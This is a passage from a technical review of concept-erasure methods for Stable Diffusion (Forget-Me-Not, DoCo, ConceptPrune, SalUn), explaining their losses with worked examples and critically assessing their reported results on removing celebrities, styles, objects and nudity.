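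The retention figures are probably the stronger result, because the gaps are wide and appear for several objects. After tench was removed, for instance, the share of recognisable goldfish fell from 98.2% to 59.6% with UCE but only to 96.3% with TICoE. The adversarial figures need more caution. All the UnlearnDiffAtk rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test prompts, so TICoE's lead over Co-Erasing would amount to four images. The rate also moved erratically when Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts in the blend: 26% with 10 prompts, 12% with 20, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. Some of that variation is presumably noise, but removing the blend altogether raised the rate from 2% to 38%. That difference is too large to dismiss as noise, so the varied text probably contributes much of TICoE's resistance to adversarial prompts.

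## Forget-Me-Not: turning attention away from a concept

In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the U-Net to pay as little attention as possible to a concept's name, a method they call attention re-steering. Unlike ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE, it does not specify how the model should respond to the concept after the edit. The idea behind re-steering goes back to an early version of the paper, a University of Oregon project report, in which Zhang (2023) noted that a concept's presence in a picture correlates strongly with the attention that the image locations give to its name. If that attention causes the concept to appear, reducing it should make the concept disappear.

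### The training loop

The developer supplies a few pictures of the concept, real or generated, and a prompt that names it, such as "a photo of Elon Musk". The program also needs to know which tokens in the prompt belong to the concept. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Training then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a reference picture x_0, a prompt, a step number t and a grid of noise ε at random.
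2. Mix the picture with the noise, as in ordinary training, to get x_t.
3. Run the U-Net on x_t with the prompt, and collect the attention maps from its cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion has 16 of these layers.
4. Take the maps of the concept's tokens, square every entry and add up the squares.
5. Adjust the weights to make this sum smaller.

The sum in the fourth step is the whole loss:

L = Σ_layers Σ_p Σ_k A[p, k]²

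where p runs over the image locations, k runs over the concept's tokens, and A[p, k] is the share of its attention that location p gives to token k. Zhang illustrates this with a grid of 3 by 3 locations and a prompt of eight tokens. The attention scores then form a table of nine rows and eight columns, and the loss uses only the concept's columns.

Suppose one location gives 0.4 of its attention to "Musk", 0.3 to "Elon" and 0.3 to the other tokens. This location adds 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the loss. If training lowers the first two shares to 0.1 each, it adds only 0.02. The shares have to add up to 1, so the attention taken from "Musk" and "Elon" moves to the other tokens in the prompt, which now get 0.8.

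Forget-Me-Not's loss does not use the U-Net's noise prediction, unlike the losses in ESD and Concept Ablation. Each step runs only one network, once, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the method can remove a concept in as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds.

That figure is close to a best case. The paper gives 30 seconds for "certain concepts", with Elon Musk as the example, but other experiments in it ran for 350 steps on broccoli and 550 on Van Gogh. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of styles and objects, measured 350 seconds. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts, measured averages of 224 to 449 seconds, depending on the type of concept. Several minutes is still fast, but no faster than Concept Ablation's own estimate of five minutes.

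The 2023 algorithm loops "until Concept forgotten" but has no rule for deciding when that has happened. The loss can keep falling after the concept has disappeared from the images, so someone has to look at the outputs and choose when to stop.

### Concept inversion and the choice of weights

Some concepts have no convenient name, such as a style the developer knows only from a picture. For these, Forget-Me-Not has an optional first stage called concept inversion. It uses textual inversion, a technique that searches for token vectors from which the model reproduces a given set of images. The training loop then reduces attention to the new tokens instead of to a name.

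Inversion can also help when a concept already has a name. A name carries several meanings, and inversion may isolate the one that matters. When the group removed Elon Musk this way, the pictures kept more of their original poses and details. For "airplane", however, training on the word worked and training on the inverted tokens failed. The group suspect that reducing attention to those tokens quickly breaks the model's ability to generate images, though they did not test this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also warn in the instructions for their code that the result depends on the wording of the prompts, the starting tokens and the number of tokens.

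The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Forget-Me-Not compared training the whole U-Net with training only the cross-attention layers, keeping every setting the same except the number of steps. Both could remove a concept, but the model collapsed after fewer steps when the whole U-Net was trained. When the concept was broccoli, this happened before the removal was complete.

This is probably because the loss does not measure image quality. Training can lower it by distorting anything that feeds into the attention maps, including the layers that form shapes and textures for every prompt. Training only the cross-attention weights leaves those other layers intact. This limits the damage but does not prevent it, because every prompt also passes through the cross-attention layers.

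### The two baselines

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their method with two simple alternatives. The first is token blacklisting, which replaces the concept's tokens in the prompt or deletes them from the model's dictionary. It takes effect instantly but leaves the image network unchanged, so a user can run textual inversion on a few photographs to find another vector that produces the same person. Blacklisting also affects other concepts that share a token. For example, deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" could stop the model from drawing Bill Clinton.

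The second baseline, naive fine-tuning, trains the model to associate the concept's name with unrelated pictures. This removes the concept, but the group found that it damages others. After they trained the model to associate "Johnny Depp" with pictures generated from "a photo of man", details of those pictures also appeared in images of Batman, Bill Gates and Taylor Swift.

Both baselines are weak, because blacklisting does not change what the image network can draw and naive fine-tuning does nothing to protect other concepts. Concept Ablation would have been a fairer comparison. Forget-Me-Not also gives its overall comparison of the three methods as a table of verbal judgements, such as "successfully removes concept", with no measurements.

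Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later made that comparison in a revised workshop version of *Forget-Me-Not*. They removed "french horn" with three methods, then prompted each model for a violin. ESD damaged the violin. Concept Ablation, with "instrument" as the anchor, turned French horns into violins, because Stable Diffusion mostly draws violins for "instrument". Forget-Me-Not removed the features of the French horn and kept the violin recognisable. This illustrates well how an anchor can go wrong, but it's based on one concept and a handful of pictures.

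### ConceptBench and the Memorization Score

Forget-Me-Not introduces ConceptBench to test its method. ConceptBench is a collection of concepts with example images from LAION, the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. It has three categories: identities (people, fictional characters, animal breeds and brands), objects, and styles such as Van Gogh, pixel art and neon. Some concepts are nested, so researchers can remove "corgi" and check what happens to "dog".

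Much of the evidence consists of sample pictures. Forget-Me-Not reports one experiment that removed Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from the same model, then generated pictures of a man, a woman, Bill Gates and Emma Watson. All four remained recognisable, though poses and style changed slightly for the man and for Gates. The paper concludes that the method probably affects closely related concepts more than distant ones.

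For a number, they introduced the Memorization Score. For Elon Musk, they took a small set of his photographs and ran textual inversion on them twice, once with the original model and once with the edited one. They passed each resulting set of tokens through the text encoder and computed the cosine similarity between the output and the encoder's vector for "Elon Musk". If the similarity is lower for the edited model, the photographs have become less closely tied to the name. Inversion gives a somewhat different answer each time, so they averaged five runs. The 2024 version also gives CLIP scores. The concepts are listed here by how far their Memorization Score fell:

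| Concept | Memorization Score before | after | fall | CLIP score before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.233 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
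| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 0.266 |

Every Memorization Score fell, as intended, but it is hard to say what a given fall means. Van Gogh ended at 0.684, while apple started at 0.696, and unedited Stable Diffusion draws apples without trouble. A score near 0.7 therefore does not show that a concept is gone. The zebra is an even clearer case. Its score fell by 0.073, about as much as the horse's, but its CLIP score barely moved, so the edited model was probably still drawing zebras or something very close to them.

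The score also varies between versions of the work. In Zhang's project report, Elon Musk's score fell from 0.863 before removal to 0.585 after it, while in the later paper it fell by only 0.095. His score on the unedited model differs by 0.080 between the two versions, which is nearly as large as the fall in the paper. Mickey Mouse's score fell less in the report (0.027) than in the paper (0.112). Different photographs or settings might explain these discrepancies, but small differences in the score are clearly weak evidence.

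A more basic problem is that the Memorization Score can fall even if textual inversion recovers a vector that still produces perfect pictures of Musk. The score runs textual inversion on the edited model, but it measures only how far the recovered vector lies from the name. Yet Forget-Me-Not rejects token blacklisting because textual inversion can recover the concept.

### The nudity test

Forget-Me-Not also tried to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It trained the model on eight images generated from the prompt "a photo of naked", which consistently produced nude people. The evaluation consisted of four pairs of pictures. In one, a naked man became a group of smiling women. In another, the person disappeared, and the last two showed people with clothes on.

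This shows that the method can change the response to one prompt, but not how the model responds to the thousands of other prompts that can lead to nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was also a fairly easy test case, since its developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data. On the I2P prompts, *MACE* reports 586 nudity detections for version 2.1 and 743 for version 1.4.

In a broader test in the same paper, on version 1.4, Forget-Me-Not lowered the count from 743 to 424, while UCE lowered it to 182 and ESD-u to 123. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 155, but those of female genitalia only from 18 to 17. Wei and colleagues tested Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1 with prompts for seven kinds of unsafe content, including sexual images. The edit barely changed the share of images without the unsafe content, which rose from 66.2% to 66.7%.

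### What the model draws instead

The strongest argument for Forget-Me-Not is that a developer doesn't have to choose a replacement concept, or anchor. In the 2024 version, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an anchor overwrites the model's knowledge with something arbitrary, and that letting the model return to its "natural fallback" would be better. When they set the attention to "Elon Musk" to zero during image generation, without any training, the model produced a different middle-aged man.

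Forget-Me-Not is useful when one meaning of a prompt dominates the others. "James Bond" almost always produced images of Daniel Craig, but after Forget-Me-Not removed Craig, the other Bond actors appeared. "A photo of mango" produced images of dogs, because many people name their dogs Mango and post photographs of them. Using "dog" as a negative prompt didn't fix this, since Mango is also a popular name for cats. After Forget-Me-Not weakened the connection to pets, the model produced images of the fruit.

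But the loss doesn't ensure that the model replaces the concept with something sensible. The replacement may be another man or another Bond, but it may also be a group of smiling women in place of one naked man. The researchers partly addressed this in 2024 with a second loss. They generate a picture twice, once normally and once with zero attention to the concept, and train the model to turn a noisy copy of the first picture into the second. Developers can use this loss alone or with the original one. It gives the model a definite target but requires generating the pairs first.

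The image of the middle-aged man suggests that the rest of the prompt still carries traces of the concept when its name gets no attention, a weakness *Forget-Me-Not* acknowledges. *MACE* replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Attention that training moves away from "Musk" may therefore shift to other tokens that also lead to Musk. The code for Forget-Me-Not has an option to include the end marker in the loss, but the loss still leaves out the other words.

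The concept's appearance can also survive inside the cross-attention layers, because the loss reduces attention but does not directly penalize the layers' values, which carry content into the image. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its knowledge of it. Forget-Me-Not seems closer to the first kind. Its paper defines forgetting as weakening the link between a concept and its expected appearance, a more modest goal than removing the concept. Low attention may also not be a reliable sign of success. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that attention to the target's name stayed concentrated in one area when erasure had worked and scattered across the image when it had failed. *UnlearnCanvas* found that adversarial prompts bring back many of the concepts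 that Forget-Me-Not removes, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) also tests the method after further fine-tuning.

The original loss has no term for retention either, so Forget-Me-Not relies on short training and a limited set of weights to protect other concepts. This can leave the target in place or damage other concepts. When the *MACE* experiments removed everyday objects such as airplanes and cats, other objects survived almost perfectly, but CLIP still recognised the targets in 96.96% of the images, compared with 98.63% before. In the unsafe-content test of Wei and colleagues, the share of images that correctly showed harmless but similar-looking things fell from 73.2% to 24.3%, even though the unsafe content hardly decreased.

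Poorly chosen settings could explain some of these results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues admit that the method may need tuning by hand for each concept, and the instructions for their code list the number of steps and the learning rate (which controls the size of each weight change) as settings to adjust. Tuning by hand is manageable for one celebrity but not for hundreds of concepts, and it removes much of the advantage of a 30-second edit. They also admit that the method has difficulty with abstract concepts, perhaps because these may have no single word or image region where attention gathers, which would leave little attention for the loss to reduce.

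A face occupies such a region, and the code instructions suggest counting only the attention from the face's pixels. *MACE* later built this idea into its training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) weakens attention to selected prompt positions to stop a model from copying its training images.

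## DoCo: making the target concept's outputs indistinguishable from a harmless one's

DoCo, short for Domain Correction, uses an anchor, as Concept Ablation does, but changes how training compares the target with it. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods remove a concept for the training prompts and similar ones, but often fail on other prompts that lead to the same concept. For example, "Starry Night" refers to a Van Gogh painting without naming him. Their paper appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

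### Matching pairs and matching distributions

Concept Ablation matches noise predictions only for a limited set of prompt pairs. If every training prompt for Van Gogh includes his name, the U-Net can reach a low loss by changing only its response to the name. UCE has a similar limitation because it matches keys and values only for listed phrases.

DoCo's stated goal is to match distributions, so that the pictures the edited model draws for the target, taken together, look like the pictures the original model draws for the anchor. This differs from matching outputs pair by pair. Suppose three noisy pictures lead to the outputs 1, 2 and 3 with the anchor prompt, and to 3, 1 and 2 with the target prompt. The paired outputs differ, with squared errors of 4, 1 and 1, but the two collections contain the same numbers, so a program given only the collections could not tell them apart.

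DoCo differs less from earlier work than Wu and colleagues suggest, since Kumari and colleagues also set out to match the target's image distribution to the anchor's. Matching predictions pair by pair is the stricter condition. If every prediction for the target equals the corresponding prediction for the anchor, the two collections of predictions are identical, but identical collections can still contain mismatched pairs. So matching distributions has no advantage in principle on prompts that neither method has trained on. Any advantage has to come from the second network DoCo uses to measure the difference. That network might learn to detect general signs of a concept, such as Van Gogh's brushstrokes, and training would then suppress those signs wherever they appear. Wu and colleagues write only that they expect better generalisation.

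### The discriminator

The second network, called the discriminator, estimates which of the two prompts led to a given output. DoCo borrows this arrangement from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator and a discriminator train against each other. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to adversarial prompts. DoCo doesn't train on such prompts, and Wu and colleagues report no tests with them.

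Comparing finished images would be difficult, because the model produces each one through a long chain of denoising steps. DoCo compares latents after a single step instead:

1. Take a picture that the original model generated for the anchor prompt, and mix it with noise to get x_t.
2. Run the U-Net on x_t twice, once with the target prompt c and once with the anchor prompt a.
3. Use each noise prediction to take one denoising step. This gives two slightly cleaner latents, x_{t−1}(c) and x_{t−1}(a).
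4. Pass both latents to the discriminator D, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, its estimate of the probability that the latent came from the anchor prompt.
5. Adjust the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and adjust the U-Net to make them less accurate.

The last step corresponds to a min-max objective:

min_θ max_D  E[ log D(x_{t−1}(a)) ] + E[ log( 1 − D(x_{t−1}(c)) ) ]

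The discriminator's updates raise this value and the U-Net's updates lower it. If D gives 0.9 to the anchor's latent and 0.1 to the target's, the value is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If D cannot tell them apart and gives 0.5 to both, the value is 2 · log 0.5, or about −1.39. With an optimal discriminator, this is the lowest value the U-Net can reach, and only when the two distributions are identical.

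DoCo's discriminator is far from perfect. It is a PatchGAN, a small network with five convolutional layers that scores regions of an image separately. Training runs for 2,000 iterations of eight examples each. The first 1,000 update only the discriminator, presumably because an untrained one would push the U-Net in random directions, so the U-Net changes only during the last 1,000. If the discriminator misses some sign of Grumpy Cat, this objective doesn't make the U-Net remove it.

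The paper's description starts from pictures of the anchor, as in the first step above, but its formula takes the second average over pictures of the target. A lightly noised picture of Grumpy Cat would still show Grumpy Cat after one denoising step, almost regardless of what the U-Net predicted. The discriminator could then separate the two groups by their starting pictures alone, and changing the U-Net would hardly help. Using the same anchor picture for both prompts avoids this problem.

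Wu and colleagues describe the discriminator as simulating a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The comparison is loose because DoCo's discriminator identifies which prompt a latent came from. If it failed, that would not show that the model has forgotten any particular training picture.

The objective also doesn't specify which concept's outputs should change. The U-Net could make the two outputs indistinguishable by drawing Grumpy Cats as ordinary cats, drawing ordinary cats as Grumpy Cats, or doing some of both. DoCo therefore needs a second component to keep the anchor's outputs the same.

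### The concept-preserving gradient

For retention, DoCo uses the same loss as Concept Ablation, the ordinary training loss on pictures of the anchor. Earlier methods minimise the sum of a loss like this and the unlearning loss, so the two may push the same weights in opposite directions. DoCo instead uses gradient surgery, a technique from multi-task learning that removes the conflicting part of one gradient before the update.

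A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Let G_u be the gradient of the unlearning loss and G_r the gradient of the retention loss. If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, a small step that reduces the unlearning loss does not raise the retention loss, and DoCo uses G_u unchanged. If the angle is larger, DoCo uses

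G = G_u − λ · (G_u · G_r / ‖G_r‖²) · G_r

where λ controls how much of the conflicting part to remove. Its default value of 1 removes all of it.

Take a model with only two weights, an unlearning gradient of (1, −2) and a retention gradient of (1, 1). Their product is 1 − 2 = −1, so they conflict. The squared length of G_r is 2, and the formula gives

G = (1, −2) + ½ · (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5)

The dot product of this update and G_r is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the update no longer conflicts with retention. Without surgery, a step of size 0.1 would lower the unlearning loss by about 0.5 and raise the retention loss by about 0.1. With surgery, the unlearning loss falls by about 0.45 and the retention loss stays the same to first order.

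Wu and colleagues conclude that the optimisation direction will not impair the model's utility, which is more than the mathematics supports. The change in retention loss is zero only for an infinitely small step. Suppose the retention loss in the example is (u² + v²)/2, where u and v are the two weights and both equal 1. Its gradient is (1, 1), as before. The step of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.85, 1.15), and the loss rises from 1 to about 1.02. The increase is small, but training takes 1,000 steps and estimates each gradient from only a few pictures. When the two gradients conflict, surgery with λ = 1 prevents further damage only to a first approximation, and it does not repair damage from earlier steps.

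The retention loss also covers only the anchor. An update that leaves cats unchanged may still alter dogs or Pikachu, because the formula includes no gradient for those concepts. They remain intact only if they depend on the weights in much the same way as the anchor does, or if the edit is small.

Wu and colleagues tested this component by removing Snoopy three times: with no retention loss, with the ordinary loss added, and with gradient surgery. The first three columns give CLIP accuracy, which should be low for Snoopy and high for the others. The last column gives FID for Mickey Mouse, apparently measured against the unedited model's pictures, so a low value means his appearance changed little.

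| Retention method | Snoopy (erased) | Mickey (kept) | SpongeBob (kept) | FID for Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50% | 77.25% | 81.50% | 107.59 |
| Ordinary loss added | 60.25% | 92.00% | 86.75% | 47.54 |
| Gradient surgery | 35.77% | 89.24% | 87.20% | 33.21 |

Adding the ordinary loss protected the other characters but left much of Snoopy in place. Surgery protected them about as well and removed nearly as much of Snoopy as training without any retention loss. This is good evidence that surgery helps, though the comparison includes only one version of the ordinary loss. Giving that loss less weight would presumably have removed more of Snoopy but protected Mickey less, and it might have narrowed the gap with surgery.

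### Characters, styles and celebrities

DoCo and SPM performed about equally well when erasing a single character, Snoopy. DoCo lowered CLIP accuracy for Snoopy from 93.01% to 35.77%, compared with 38.62% for ESD, 40.25% for SPM and 74.87% for Concept Ablation. SPM preserved Mickey slightly better than DoCo did (92.12% against 89.24%) but SpongeBob worse (81.00% against 87.20%).

Removing Snoopy and Mickey from the same model separated the methods more clearly:

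| Method | Snoopy (erased) | Mickey (erased) | SpongeBob (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.01% | 93.25% | 90.38% |
| ESD | 46.05% | 30.15% | 17.75% |
| Concept Ablation | 71.25% | 63.87% | 80.37% |
| SPM | 39.50% | 28.87% | 80.21% |
| DoCo | 38.11% | 27.77% | 85.44% |

ESD removed SpongeBob, who was not a target, more thoroughly than either of its targets. DoCo had the best figure in every column, but it led SPM in removal by only a little over one percentage point. When Wu and colleagues removed SpongeBob as well, he was still more recognisable in DoCo's images (31.65%) than in SPM's (23.12%).

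DoCo also did well at removing artists' styles. After it removed Van Gogh's style, CLIP accuracy for that style was 31.08%, compared with 41.26% for Concept Ablation and 42.19% for SPM. DoCo and ESD had similar accuracy for Picasso after removing his style, at 32.15% and 32.38%, but ESD damaged other painters' styles far more. Accuracy for Van Gogh was 74.41% after ESD removed Picasso's style and 97.81% after DoCo removed it.

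However, CLIP accuracy can stay high even when the styles that should survive have changed. After Van Gogh's style was removed, accuracy for Picasso's style was 100% with both DoCo and SPM. But FID for the Picasso images was 65.44 with DoCo and 35.39 with SPM, so DoCo had changed them considerably more. For Rembrandt, DoCo changed the images slightly less than SPM did (53.16 against 56.12).

Wu and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare generated pictures with four real paintings by each artist and rate the similarity of style from 1 to 5. Low ratings meant successful removal. SPM averaged 1.76, DoCo 1.79 and Concept Ablation 2.38. Wu and colleagues argue that SPM's pictures were disorganised and hard to interpret, while DoCo's looked more natural. Their sample pictures may support this, but participants rated only similarity of style, not how natural or interpretable the pictures were.

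For celebrities, the measure was the cosine distance between a generated face and the average face in a set of clean images of that person, so a higher distance means a weaker likeness. Removing LeBron James with DoCo raised his distance from 0.71 to 0.91, slightly higher than ESD at 0.90 and SPM at 0.88. Removing Cristiano Ronaldo raised his from 0.75 to 0.89, the same as with SPM. Concept Ablation left Ronaldo's distance at 0.75, so by this measure it did not weaken his likeness.

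These numbers may be imprecise. When DoCo removed James, Ronaldo's distance fell from 0.75 to 0.65, which would mean that erasing one athlete made the model better at drawing another. Random variation seems a likelier explanation. If chance can move the distance by 0.10, the 0.14 rise in Ronaldo's distance after his own removal is not very strong evidence of erasure, and the 0.01 gap between DoCo and ESD for James is too small to matter.

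### Nudity

Wu and colleagues claim in the published paper's abstract that DoCo also works on offensive concepts. The results tables cover only characters, styles and celebrities, but a bar chart shows one test on nudity, using the I2P prompts. The paper has no results for the violence, hate or other unsafe content that I2P also covers.

The unedited model produced 1,854 NudeNet detections. DoCo reduced the total by 75.67%, to about 451, and SPM reduced it by 77.99%, while ESD and Concept Ablation each reduced it by at most about 51%. Armpits, bellies and feet accounted for 1,019 of the original detections, or 55%. Wu and colleagues report that DoCo did better than SPM on female breasts and buttocks, which would matter more than SPM's small lead in the total.

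The large lead over ESD is less convincing. In the *MACE* experiments, ESD-u removed 83% of the detections on the same prompts. The starting count there was much lower, so the two papers must have set up the detector differently. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable, but the gap between ESD's two results suggests that DoCo's comparison used a weaker version of ESD or less suitable settings. Wu and colleagues also give no retention figures for the model with nudity removed, so it is unclear how much the 76% reduction damaged ordinary pictures of people.

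### "Starry Night" and "Husky"

The main argument for DoCo is that it generalises to prompts outside its training set. Wu and colleagues support this with example images. After DoCo removed "Van Gogh", the prompt "Starry Night" no longer produced his painting, and after it removed "Dog", "Husky" no longer produced a husky. The earlier methods failed on both prompts, and Kumari and colleagues had already reported this kind of failure for Concept Ablation. ESD and Concept Ablation also still produced Mickey Mouse from a long, complicated prompt after he had been removed, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the methods' dependence on their training prompts.

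But no table measures any of this. A handful of pictures cannot show how often the removal carries over, or whether it works for most related prompts or only these two. A proper test would generate many images for each of a long list of related prompts and count how many still show the concept. It would also check nearby prompts that should keep working. For example, someone who asks for a starry night may just want a night sky, and an edit that suppresses Van Gogh's version could spoil ordinary ones too.

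The I2P test comes closest to measuring generalisation to unseen prompts, since many of its prompts never mention nudity. DoCo clearly generalised better on it than the ESD and Concept Ablation models in the same chart. SPM, which doesn't use a discriminator, removed slightly more nudity in total than DoCo. Matching distributions may therefore help with unseen prompts, but other methods can apparently do as well without it.

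## ConceptPrune: setting to zero the weights that respond to a concept

ConceptPrune removes a concept without training the model. It runs the model on prompts with and without the target concept, finds the weights that carry the strongest signals for the concept, and sets them to zero. DoCo, ESD and Concept Ablation instead train the U-Net for hundreds or thousands of steps towards a new response. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) took the idea for ConceptPrune from research on language models, which found that certain neurons become active for particular tasks and that disturbing them makes the model worse at those tasks. They presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

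### From paired prompts to a mask

The developer first writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh, one pair is "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" (the target prompt) and "a cat" (the reference prompt), and other pairs replace the cat with other animals and things. For nudity, only the target prompts have "naked" before a word for a person. The model runs on both sets from the same starting noise, so any difference in its activity comes from the prompt.

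ConceptPrune changes only one matrix in each of the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5: W, which compresses the neurons' values. The entry W_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j to output i. Chavhan and colleagues call the entries they set to zero "skilled neurons", but each entry is a single connection, so the method can remove some of a neuron's connections and keep others.

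To rank the connections they use the Wanda score, which other researchers devised for shrinking language models:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

Here ‖h_j‖ is the norm of neuron j's values, which is the square root of the sum of their squares over all image locations and prompts. A weight contributes little when either it or its neuron's activity is very small, even if the other is large. ConceptPrune deletes some of the connections with the highest scores, whereas pruning to shrink a language model deletes those with the lowest.

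At each denoising step, the program computes a target score S* from the target prompts and a reference score S from the reference prompts. It marks a connection if

S*_ij is in the top k% of row i, and S*_ij > S_ij

A row holds all the connections into one output. The first condition finds the connections that matter most when the concept is in the prompt, but many of these also help to draw the cat. The second condition is meant to filter those out.

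Finally, the program combines the masks by setting a connection's weight to zero if it marked that connection at any of the first few denoising steps. For styles and objects, k is 2% and the program uses the first 10 of 50 steps. For nudity, k is 1% and it uses the first 9. Chavhan and colleagues suggest that so few steps are enough because styles and objects form early and the model adds fine detail later.

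### One row by hand

Take a row with four weights:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Norm with target prompts | 8 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Norm with reference prompts | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Target score | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Reference score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |

With k = 50%, only the weights with the two highest target scores, 4 and 3, qualify. ConceptPrune sets the first weight to zero because its target score of 4 is higher than its reference score of 1. It keeps the third weight because its reference score is higher than its target score of 3. The row becomes 0, 2, 1, 0.1. Ranking by weight size alone would have selected the second and third weights, and ranking by activity alone would have selected the first and fourth.

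The example also shows two weaknesses. The first weight had a reference score of 1, so setting it to zero removes its contribution to harmless prompts too. The second condition is also very easy to meet. Both scores contain the same |W_ij|, which cancels out, so the condition only requires the neuron to be more active with the concept than without it. A neuron with norms of 8.1 and 8 would pass, as would one with norms of 8 and 2. Chavhan and colleagues take a higher target score to mean that the weight predominantly influences the target concept, but a difference of 0.1 would hardly justify that.

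### Results with ordinary prompts

On the I2P prompts, ConceptPrune reduced the number of images with nudity by 94.1%, from 796 to 47. ESD reduced it by 88% and UCE by 85.6%. Both methods did better here than in UCE's own paper, so ConceptPrune's advantage does not seem to come from using unusually weak versions of the other two methods.

When ConceptPrune was used to erase each of the ten Imagenette objects in turn, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average, compared with 2.7% for UCE, 4.1% for Forget-Me-Not and 12.5% for ESD. Average accuracy on the other nine objects was 80.4% for ConceptPrune and 80.2% for UCE. For ConceptPrune, this accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 98.6% depending on which object was erased.

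ConceptPrune probably erases artists' styles less well than its results suggest. Chavhan and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 50 prompts for each of five artists, each naming a painting and its painter. They counted a success whenever the edited model's image matched the prompt less well than the original model's image did. ConceptPrune scored 94.0%, Forget-Me-Not 82.4%, Concept Ablation 65.2%, ESD 49.2% and UCE 44.0%. But an image that has lost the subject of the painting also matches the prompt less well, so some of these successes may be damaged images rather than erased styles. On everyday COCO captions, the CLIP score (times 100) fell from 31.3 to 29.9 with ConceptPrune but stayed at 31.3 with UCE.

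ConceptPrune sets very few weights to zero, about 0.12% of the model according to Chavhan and colleagues. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports a similar share for removing parachutes, 0.09% or 0.99 million weights. Although ConceptPrune skips training, it was not the fastest method in that test. The edit took 23 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for ESD and 1.4 seconds for UCE.

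Pruning can also change an attribute instead of removing a subject. Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts about men with prompts about women to find the "male" and "female" connections, pruned one set or the other, and generated images of people in 35 professions. The depicted person's gender switched 87% of the time. This required stronger settings (5% and 20 steps), and sometimes the person disappeared from the image.

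Chavhan and colleagues call the removal permanent. They argue that developers could distribute pruned models without worrying that someone will remove the safeguard, and they report better resistance to adversarial prompts than ESD or UCE. However, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that concepts removed by pruning are partly recoverable.

### Several concepts, and their close relatives

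To remove several objects, ConceptPrune makes a mask for each and zeroes every connection that appears in any mask. In the multi-object test, the classifier still recognised the erased objects in 7% of ConceptPrune's images and 4% of UCE's. ConceptPrune's FID was slightly better than UCE's (17.5 against 17.7), but its CLIP score was clearly worse (29.9 against 31.0), so it is hard to accept Chavhan and colleagues' conclusion that ConceptPrune is better at keeping the model's other abilities.

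ConceptPrune acknowledges that removing a very large number of objects may degrade the images. This is likely, because if each concept took a separate 2% of a matrix, removing 20 concepts would set 40% of it to zero. Overlap between the masks would reduce the total, but the concepts would then share weights, which is a separate problem.

The same problem appears when ConceptPrune removes a single object. After Chavhan and colleagues removed "English springer", the model also lost a few related dog breeds. This may be because the target prompts had the form "an English springer in a park", while the reference prompts had the form "a park" and mentioned no dog. A connection that responds to dogs in general therefore meets both conditions as easily as one that responds only to springers. Reference prompts such as "a dog in a park" would probably have protected the other breeds better, at least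 where the model uses separate weights for them.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) criticises ConceptPrune, arguing that one neuron can encode several concepts, so removing it to erase one harms the others. Styles show the same pattern as the dogs, even though their reference prompts are closer to the target prompts. In the brain-inspired paper's tests, the styles of five other artists were missing from 39.2% of images after ConceptPrune removed Van Gogh's, compared with 6.2% for the unedited model. Unrelated objects such as apples and bicycles were almost unaffected, so the damage seems to be concentrated in concepts close to the target.

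Chavhan and colleagues give one piece of evidence that the weights for a style are separate from those for the subject. When they instead pruned the connections with higher reference scores, the Van Gogh style stayed and the object disappeared. They show this only in sample pictures.

### Choosing weights by their gradients

ConceptPrune was not the first method to look for the weights behind a concept. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used gradients for this. They compute the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target and measure how strongly it would react to a small change in each weight. Weights whose gradient is at or above the median, ignoring the sign, count as salient. SalUn then fine-tunes only these, with the loss

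L = E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t, c′, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² ] + β · L_retain

where c is the target, c′ is some other concept, and L_retain is the ordinary training loss on harmless pictures. The first term resembles Concept Ablation's loss, so the mask is the main new ingredient.

A threshold at the median selects half of the weights, so it doesn't locate a concept very precisely. Still, which half it selects seems to matter. Fan and colleagues removed "airplane" from a small image generator, then repeated the edit with a random mask. The random mask led to noise for some airplane prompts and worse pictures for several other classes.

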